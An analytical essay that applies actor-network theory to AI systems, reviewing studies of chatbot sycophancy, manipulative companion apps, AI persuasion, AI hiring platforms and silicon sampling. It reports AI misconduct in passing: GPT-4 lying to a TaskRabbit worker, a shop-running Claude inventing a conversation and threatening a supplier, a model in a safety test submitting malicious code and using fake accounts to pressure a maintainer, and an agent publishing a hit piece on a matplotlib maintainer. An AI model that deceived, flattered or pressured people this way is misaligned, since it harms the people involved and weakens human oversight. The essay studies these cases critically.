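Callon and Law hold that action has no identifiable source. To them, "Pasteur developed a vaccine" is a convenient but deceptive shortcut, because it leaves out the laboratories, colleagues and sheep that also had a part in it. "The AI enrolled forty volunteers" would be the same kind of shortcut. Someone who uses the theory to argue that an AI can enroll people therefore cannot also use it to give the AI sole credit or sole blame.

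The second claim is about events, so testing it requires a record of what happened, which could contradict it. Suppose forty people do come to the beach on Saturday. If the organizer wrote the invitations and the agent only sent them out, the agent served only as a mailing system. If the same forty people come every year, nobody enrolled them this time. If the agent came up with the carpools and found each reluctant volunteer a reason to come, and the volunteers say this is why they came, the case for calling it the enroller is fairly strong, whether or not it wanted a clean beach.

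## Problematization and interessement: becoming needed and loosening rival ties

Callon headed his discussion of problematization "how to become indispensable," a demanding standard for a chatbot, since many things are useful without being indispensable. A pocket dictionary, for example, gives a reader the meaning of a word but doesn't affect why the reader wanted it. To problematize, a chatbot would have to restate what a person wants, identify an obstacle to getting it alone, and present itself as a necessary step toward it. It would then be, at least in theory, an obligatory passage point for that person.

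A chatbot's popularity also doesn't show whether it redefines its users. One with a hundred million users may answer every question as the user put it and redefine none of them, while one with twelve users could convince all twelve that their real problem is something only the chatbot understands.

Interessement concerns the user's other ties. In Callon's triangle, the chatbot is A, the user is B, and C, D and E are the friends, doctors, websites and rival chatbots that might tell the user something different. For interessement to succeed, some of those ties have to weaken, and their weakening has to help hold the user in the role the chatbot has offered. Washing machines ended a lot of conversation at village wash-houses, but this was not interessement because, like the starfish in the Bay, they offered nobody a role. Time spent with a chatbot is even weaker evidence of interessement than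 a lost tie, because a person can find an extra hour a day for it by watching less television.

### One conversation, reply by reply

Suppose Marta has quarreled with her brother Paul over who should look after their father at weekends. She asks a chatbot to help her write to him, and it drafts a short, polite message. The draft is useful, and the chatbot has done only what she asked.

She asks whether the message sounds cold. The chatbot praises her for being considerate, adds a line of thanks to Paul, and offers to write a version for their aunt. The praise may please her and the offer may keep her typing, but neither changes her goal, and she can still close the window and send the message.

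Then Marta complains that Paul never listens. The chatbot answers that the weekends aren't the real issue. It says she needs to feel heard, she won't get that from Paul while she is this upset, and a few evenings of talking it through with the chatbot would prepare her. This reply is a problematization because it gives Marta a new goal, an obstacle, and a way past the obstacle that depends on the chatbot. It may also be good advice, since a problematization can be right about what somebody wants.

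Marta mentions that she was going to ring her friend Ines, who knows both her and Paul. The chatbot replies that Ines is bound to feel torn, and that here Marta can say what she likes without it getting back to Paul. This is an attempt at interessement, because it steers Marta away from someone who might tell her she had been unfair. The attempt fails if Marta rings Ines that evening anyway and takes her advice, even if she goes on to spend many more hours with the chatbot.

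At the same point, the chatbot could have said that Ines sounded like the right person to ask, and that Paul might take a phone call better than a letter. It would still have interpreted what Marta wants, but it would have sent her elsewhere to get it. A chatbot that answers like this can be popular and very useful while making itself less necessary.

### Approval, flattery and the next prompt

A system that has no aim of keeping Marta could still produce the replies that qualify. One source of such replies is training on approval, in which developers show people several replies, record which one they like best, and adjust the model to produce more like it. If people prefer replies that say they are right, training makes those replies more likely, even though the developers didn't intend this. The tendency of a model to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much is called *sycophancy*.

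Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where readers had decided that the poster had behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, later used one of these models, GPT-4o, to build a neutral chatbot. Leaving out any instruction to flatter didn't make it neutral enough for their purpose, so they added a second step that removed the remaining validation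 from each reply.

Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models toward appeasement. Their experiments support part of this argument, since participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the three experiments they rated their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. But there is also pressure against flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that people had found too sycophantic, a case Cheng and colleagues cite.

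In *Reading the Praise/Prompt Machine*, Grosser and Pold describe ChatGPT's "praise/prompt envelope", in which the chatbot surrounds its answer with validation and a further question. The chatbot's offer to write to Marta's aunt is an example. They found the pattern by close reading, using staged three-way conversations and prompts meant to bring it out. In *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking*, Grosser previews a browser extension that exposes the pattern while the user chats.

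The closing question is a very small problematization, since it suggests a want that the user hadn't expressed and a way to meet it. But it names no obstacle, and the user loses nothing by ignoring it. Grosser and Pold say that OpenAI engineered the envelope to keep people talking. Close reading can show that the pattern exists, but it is poor evidence of why it exists or how much longer it keeps people talking.

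Companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner, sometimes go further when the user tries to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six such apps. Five of them answered goodbyes with manipulative replies, including appeals to guilt, hints about what the user would miss, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. Of these mechanisms, this one looks most like the mesh of the biologists' collectors, because someone who says goodbye is usually on the way to something else. The replies increased engagement, but the audit doesn't establish whether users saw less of their friends.

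Memory can loosen rival ties in a less obvious way. A chatbot that keeps notes on past conversations can resume discussing Marta's quarrel with Paul where she left off, while Ines would need to hear the story from the beginning. Talking to Ines is now more work by comparison, even though the friendship is no worse than before. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to make people feel understood with less effort. They didn't test this, because their chatbot kept nothing from one session to the next, but participants still felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks went on.

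### Quarrels and confidants

In the most realistic of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other to treat them as the reverse. Afterward, participants rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Those who had talked with the flattering version scored 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship and 25% higher on how right they thought they had been.

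Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. Flattery lowered their willingness to repair by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Half of those who had been flattered apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

The other party to a quarrel is a rival in Callon's sense. Paul thinks Marta is being selfish, the chatbot tells her she is being reasonable, and she can't easily accept both descriptions. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. These results show a tie weakening, but only in people's stated intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked whether anyone later apologized.

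The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap could therefore come partly from the critical chatbot, which may have pushed people toward an apology they would not otherwise have considered. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in a side experiment with 1,099 people, and found that a flattering one did not make participants blame the other party more or consider the other side less. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologize, but the result makes it more likely that criticism accounts for some of the gap.

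In their main experiments, 592 participants described a personal problem, named the person they would normally take it to (someone like Ines), and discussed it with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Compared with those who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the flattering one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26). Both effects are small, but they suggest that a chatbot can give someone less reason to call Ines even if it never criticizes her.

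Ibrahim and colleagues then ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, who discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in twelve sessions, or had no chatbot. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the flattered group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its interactions with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70, though it spent as much time with others as the neutral group did and felt no less understood by them. The researchers had picked topics on which the user was doing something unwise, where flattery is most likely to matter, so the effects may be smaller in everyday conversations.

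### More minutes a day

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free). People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for those using text. Because assignment was random, this difference shows that design can cause heavier use.

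The effect of heavier use is harder to determine. Participants who talked longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a small overall fall in socializing could have come from the season or the holidays.

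Two other findings from the trial are evidence against the idea that a chatbot isolates people simply by holding their attention. At equal time of use, people who used the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text. By the researchers' automated count, the text chatbot reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, much as Marta's chatbot might have sent her to Ines.

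A smaller trial included the missing comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the 183 participants did their assigned activity daily for 21 days, and the app had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the app. The trial was small enough that it could easily have missed effects as small as those that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

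### Did the loneliness come first?

People with few friends have more reason to open a chatbot. If that fully explains heavy use, heavy users would have weak social ties even if chatbots did nothing to loosen them. In Callon's terms, interessement would have little left to cut. Studies differ in how well they can rule out this explanation.

| Design | Can it exclude the explanation that weak ties came first? |
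|---|---|
| One survey of heavy and light users | No |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | Partly. They can show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both |
| Random assignment to different kinds of chatbot | Yes for the kind of chatbot, no for the amount of use |
| Random assignment to use a chatbot or abstain | Yes, among people willing to take part |

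Much of the evidence on companion apps comes from surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. This finding is consistent with either explanation.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and got different results from two measures. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use went on to become lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is probably the better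 guide, and it favors the rival explanation that feeling disconnected leads people to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn considers both directions possible and finds the effect of chatbots on loneliness more surprising than the reverse.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being, as one would expect from interessement. The researchers corrected statistically for the nearly two thirds of users who dropped out, but this kind of correction cannot rule out that a bereavement or a move to a new city both reduced someone's social contact and led them to use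 the app.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe the psychological consequences of AI companionship as hotly contested, and some findings are favorable. A study by De Freitas, covered in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that companions reduced loneliness about as much as human interaction did. That doesn't establish whether companions loosen ties to other people, because someone who feels better after an hour with a companion may find it easier to call a friend or may no longer see the need.

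### Two weeks without it

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the most direct approach and removed the chatbot. They recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked access. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and met people in person more often, by 0.18. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended.

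Participants were randomly assigned to stop for one day or two weeks, so prior loneliness can't explain the difference. But they knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes, which might explain it. Dropout might also have contributed, since about 26% of the one-day group left before the end, against 14% of the two-week group, though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Some of the two-week group also cheated, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

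For these users, ordinary use of a chatbot was probably keeping ties somewhat weaker than they would otherwise have been. Flattery may have had little to do with it, since some 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. About 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned taking to other people what they would normally have taken to AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In 42% of the answers, people reported little or no change in their social lives. A chatbot that supplies a recipe removes an occasion to ring one's mother, but it doesn't redefine what anybody wants. In that respect, it is more like the washing machine than Marta's chatbot. The trial is the best evidence that chatbots weaken ties, but it did not measure whether the users had also taken on a role.

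The study by Zhao and colleagues also bears on whether AI has become an obligatory passage point for its users. The participants found ways to do without it. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in time spent working, and two weeks after the ban, the people who had abstained longer reported feeling more competent and more autonomous. Loneliness dropped more among people who had held their accounts longer, regardless of their daily hours of use, which may mean that chatbots become part of a routine over time. But the study accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who found it indispensable would have stayed out of the sample. Hours worked also don't measure how much anyone got done.

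## Enrollment: persuasion, payment, pressure and unexamined consent

Weakening a person's other ties may make her available for a new role, but someone still has to offer her one, and she has to accept it. Callon's four ways of getting actors to accept a role were violence, seduction, transaction, and consent without discussion. The first two come from the biologists' dealings with predators and larvae, so they fit people only loosely. Their nearest human equivalents are pressure and persuasion.

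### When is an opinion a role?

Enrollment requires someone to accept a role, which is something a project relies on them to do or not do. Suppose a chatbot convinces Ines that the state should pay everyone a basic income. She has changed her mind, but nobody is relying on her to do anything, so she has not been enrolled. If she agrees to hand out leaflets for a campaign on Saturday, she has a role, because the organizers are relying on her to turn up.

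Callon does treat belief as a role in one place. His summary of the roles at St. Brieuc lists scallops that anchor themselves, fishermen who are persuaded that the collectors could help restock the Bay, and colleagues who believe in the anchorage. This is reasonable for the colleagues, because the biologists mainly needed other scientists to accept the finding. It works badly for the fishermen, who could believe everything they had heard about collectors and still take the young scallops on Christmas Eve.

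Holding an opinion counts as a role only if the project needs nothing more from the person. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, so they can show that a model changes minds, but evidence of enrollment has to come from what people do.

### Arguing against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

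The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned bonuses for doing well. Nineteen professional canvassers were paid £140 an hour to take part in a later round.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
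| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 to 14 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

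Much of the models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), an earlier and much larger study, had similar results. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training also increased persuasion. In the most effective method, a second model scored at least a dozen possible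 replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with that of a much larger commercial model.

Telling the models about the person they were talking to made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average. This counts slightly against the idea that AI will enroll people by working out what each of them wants. The models did well with arguments they could have used on almost anybody, much as the biologists had pitched their project to an average fisherman.

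The 2025 study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. In the contest with the debaters, participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

These effects on opinion are large for a fifteen-minute conversation, but they fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the contest five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A short-lived effect may be enough for a campaign with a vote only days away, but the biologists at St. Brieuc needed the fishermen to stay convinced until the scallops matured.

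### Signing and giving

Two other experiments measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues 2026), models talked with British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people then had to go to a separate website, enter a name and an email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

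Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. This is enrollment on a small scale. The organization can add the signature to its total, and it now has an address for later requests.

The petition experiments also give the best evidence for distinguishing persuasion from enrollment. The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model mix several techniques, such as helping people plan when and how they would act, added 23.7. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, but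 the reversal for factual arguments is hard to explain if signing simply follows from agreeing.

In an exploratory analysis, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. This makes sense, because many people agree with a petition but never get round to signing it. A model that gets them to the website has given them a role without changing their minds.

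The effect was weaker when the task was tedious. In the first experiment, participants could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organization. Those who had talked with the persuasive model clicked about two more times on average, and this small difference depended on the child poverty petition.

The contest with human persuaders also ended with a test of behavior. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, to compete with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its lead came from larger gifts.

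These people can fairly be called donors, since they gave away their own money, but the role does not seem to have lasted. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Charities pay canvassers largely to find people who will give every month, and the experiment does not show that a model can do that.

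### Eight weeks in the background

The people in these experiments were paid to talk about a subject someone else had picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and a phone version, and had participants use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

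One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third used an ordinary chatbot until the end, when its members each had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. On a fuller three-question measure, the effect was barely detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

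The main problem was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered one. The researchers had picked basic income partly because it touches on jobs and money, which people ask chatbots about, whereas abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

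Rarity doesn't fully explain the covert argument's weaker effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings met the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained case. Timing may also have inflated the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had met the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who'd had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times its average size, but still well below that of the open conversation.

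Nobody in the covert group was asked to do anything about basic income, so even a large effect would have been persuasion only. But they were already enrolled as users of the chatbot, and the covert arguments slightly weakened that enrollment. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they found it a little more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They sent about as many messages as everyone else during the study, but they were being paid for ten conversations a week. A company that tried this on its customers would risk an enrollment it already had for a very small change in opinion.

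### Payment

Transaction is the easiest to recognize of Callon's four ways of enrolling actors. Somebody offers money for a task, and a worker accepts or declines. The worker need not believe in the project or even know what it is. Callon also allows for roles that exist before the enroller arrives, so an AI system need not have invented the job of courier to enroll someone in it.

The best-known case appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was checking the model for dangerous abilities. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

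The worker accepted a role, but in the false belief that they were helping someone with poor eyesight. Callon would not disqualify the case for that reason, since he counts tricks among the things that make enrollment work. The more serious reservation is that the model had no browser, and a researcher carried out its steps on the website.

RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, has existed since February 2026. It says that AI agents can now hire people in the real world, and it advertises more than 787,000 profiles. A profile only shows that somebody would like work, so we would have to count jobs to find out whether AI agents are enrolling people.

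Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on February 20. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software rather than through the website. This only roughly indicates how many came from AI agents, because a person can use the software channels and an agent can operate the website. The requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed none of their places filled. The other two had a worker on record, but there is no evidence that an AI agent posted either of them.

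The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, so there was no shortage of willing people. One of the researchers applied for a small job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

The site was larger by the end of May, but agents still accounted for few of its listings. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare 2026), coders read 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531. YeckehZaare excluded advertisements and other listings that offered no task, which left 779. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from a human requester and only 72 as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 were posted under 20 names, and nobody had verified the labels. Two rival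 markets were almost empty. The study covers what requesters advertised, so it doesn't show how many of the jobs were done.

According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a reporter for the German newspaper Die Zeit spoke to a researcher who had downloaded the site's internal data and found no bookings on any profile and more than 400,000 duplicates. The article also reports that three people who had said a bot hired them admitted that they had approached it first. This account is second-hand and comes from an interested party, since Artificial Studio sells AI tools and tells the story partly to advertise them, but it agrees with the public counts.

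RentAHuman reverses the situation in St. Brieuc Bay, where the biologists had roles to fill and had to find actors who would take them. On RentAHuman, tens of thousands of people had put themselves forward, and hardly anyone gave them a role. The sign-ups show that the company can recruit people, but they are little evidence of whether AI agents can do the same.

The listings at least show what such roles would involve. Requesters asked for physical action in nearly half of them, a photograph as proof in 37%, and proof of the worker's identity in 31%. Physical tasks made up 75% of the listings with an agent or bot label, against 45% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare treats the differences between the two groups as a hypothesis because so few requesters were behind them, though one would expect software to need people for physical tasks.

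AI-run shops offer a different kind of evidence, because people actually do the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The model could email staff at Andon Labs, which had set up the experiment with Anthropic, to request physical work. It once invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another supplier.

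The staff carried out the model's requests, so they did fill the role. But an arrangement between two companies had given them that role, and they would presumably have restocked the shop for a human manager too. The model was directing people whom somebody else had enrolled. A convincing case of enrollment by payment would include an offer that the agent devised, a worker who was free to refuse it, and a finished job.

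### Pressure

Callon gives no example of force against someone the biologists wanted to enroll. Pressure, a milder form of force, makes refusing unpleasant enough that accepting looks better.

The two clearest cases involve maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes go into a shared software project. In Callon's terms, they sit at an obligatory passage point that they created, since a stranger who wants to change the project needs their approval.

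In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. It had given the model internet access and turned off some of its safeguards, so the case shows what the model could do under loose conditions, not how it behaves for ordinary customers. In its assessment that October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

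Fake accounts are an effective way to pressure a volunteer maintainer. He can easily turn down one stranger who asks for a change, but if fake accounts make it seem that several people want it, he may start to wonder whether he is being unreasonable and give in.

The institute replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make an attack less likely. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A model's stated views on how to treat people are therefore a poor guide to what it will do to get past them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

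The other case happened outside any test. In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution and had set this task aside for newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that named him. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping and speculated that he felt threatened.

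The post fits Callon's vocabulary well. It gave Shambaugh a new identity, as an insecure man protecting his territory, and implied that he could clear his name by accepting the code. He kept to his own description of himself, as someone applying his project's rules. The code stayed out of the project, and the agent later posted an apology.

Neither incident shows an AI system pressuring a person into accepting a role. But two incidents are very few, and cases where pressure worked may be harder to find. A maintainer who gives in to stop the messages has less reason to write about it than one who refuses and is attacked, and may never learn that the messages came from a machine.

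### Consent without discussion

A standing permission in software closely resembles the advance consent of the fishermen's delegates. Suppose Marta uses an agent to handle her email. It asks whether it may send a reply for her, and a button next to "yes" allows all replies from now on. If she presses it, she has agreed to replies that the agent hasn't written yet. Her reasons are much like the delegates'. The agent has done well so far, and checking every reply takes time.

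A default can enroll someone without any discussion. Suppose a meeting assistant lists action points after each call and puts Marta down to circulate the minutes. If she sees the entry and leaves it there, she has accepted the role. But if she never reads the list, she hasn't accepted anything, even though her name is on it. The assistant's records look the same in both cases, and the difference only shows when somebody asks her for the minutes.

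Unread output can enroll people indirectly. A manager asks a model for a project plan, skims the first paragraph and forwards it to six colleagues. The plan makes one of them responsible for the budget and another for talking to the client. They accept these roles because the plan came from their manager, who forwarded it because it looked fine. The model defined the roles, but nobody weighed its reasons for dividing the work that way.

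Some of the people on RentAHuman were in a similar position. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, 300 were labeled "human," including every one that came through the software channels. Applicants could read the task but could not tell whether a person or a program wanted it done, or for what purpose. The delegates at St. Brieuc, by contrast, knew who the biologists were and what the collectors were for, even though they knew less about larvae than the biologists did.

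Unexamined consent is probably the most common way people come to act on an AI system's suggestions, because it takes the least effort on both sides. It is also the hardest to study. Researchers can read the transcript of an argument or find the record of a payment, but a person who sees a default and leaves it in place leaves the same trace as one who never saw it. Such consent also shows little about how firmly someone holds the role. Marta may leave her standing permission in place for years because nothing goes wrong, then withdraw it the first time the agent writes something rude to her aunt.

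The table sets out the cases by what each person was asked to become. The last row is hypothetical.

| Case | Who was asked | Role offered | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition experiments | British adults | Signatory of a real petition | Yes, 12.8 and 19.7 points more often than in the control groups |
| Save the Children experiment | Participants with a £1 bonus | Donor | Yes, but with no detectable effect on a later gift |
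| Covert arguments about basic income | Users of a research chatbot | None | Nothing to accept; opinion moved about 1 point |
| TaskRabbit test, 2023 | A gig worker | Helper of someone with poor eyesight | Yes, under a false description |
| RentAHuman, February 2026 | Anyone with a profile | Paid worker | 50,953 applications, but only two completed listings with a worker on record |
| Shop in Anthropic's office | Andon Labs staff | Restocker | Yes, by arrangement between the companies |
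| UK AI Security Institute test | A software maintainer | Gatekeeper who lets the code in | The institute reported no harm |
| Matplotlib | A volunteer maintainer | Gatekeeper who lets the code in | No |
| Standing permission for email | Marta | Sender of letters she has not read | Yes, in advance |

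## Mobilization and dissidence: who speaks for whom, and who defects

An AI system can persuade, pay or pressure people one at a time, and each time it needs only that person's acceptance. Mobilization also involves people who never dealt with the enroller. Callon's biologists met a few delegates and counted the scallop larvae in their collectors, then told a conference in Brest what the fishermen wanted and how the species behaved. For mobilization to succeed, the conference had to believe them, and the fishermen and scallops had to keep behaving as the biologists had said they would.

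This makes mobilization the hardest of the four moments for an AI system to achieve. The agent that organizes a beach cleanup becomes the residents' spokesman only if the council accepts it as one and the residents don't disown it. The arrangement also has to last, unlike the one the biologists made.

### A thing that speaks for people

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that AI models already act as spokesmen. Developers train a model on text that many people wrote, then adjust it with written principles and with rankings in which a smaller group says which answers it prefers. When the model turns down a request, the refusal draws on all three. In Callon's study, people spoke for scallops and fishermen, whereas here, Singhal writes, "a thing speaks for people." The paper uses this reversal mainly to argue about who should answer for a model's failures.

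The reversal describes something real, because a model carries people's judgments into conversations they will never hear of, much as the biologists' tables carried larvae into a conference room. But using people's words is different from speaking on their behalf. Someone who reviewed a toaster online in 2012 may have contributed a sentence or two to a model's training, but the model's output isn't presented as a statement of what she wants.

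She also has no way to repudiate it. Singhal quotes Callon's remark that a consensus of this kind "can be contested at any moment," but the toaster reviewer would first have to know that it existed. Nothing she does will undo a model's answer, whereas the scallops, which knew nothing about the biologists either, could undo the biologists' claim by staying out of the bags.

### Standing in for survey respondents

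A better test is a case where someone uses a model to answer on behalf of a population, and the real population is available for comparison. In *silicon sampling*, a researcher tells a language model to fill in a questionnaire as, say, a woman in her thirties in the United States. The researcher repeats this for many profiles and treats the answers as a survey. Pollsters and market researchers increasingly use these samples alongside real respondents or in place of them.

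*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites an impressive result from an earlier project, which built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews with real people. On a long-running American survey, the simulated respondents reproduced those people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. But the people had already spoken for themselves in the interviews. Most silicon samples use much less information, usually a few facts such as age, sex and education.

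da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested what models do with such facts. They compared models with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents into up to 687 narrow groups, by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

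- *Accuracy* measures how close the model's answers for each group are to that group's real answers.
- *Adaptability* measures whether the groups differ from one another as much as they really do.
- *Structure* measures whether the right groups differ, by ranking every pair of groups from most to least alike and correlating the model's ranking with the survey's.

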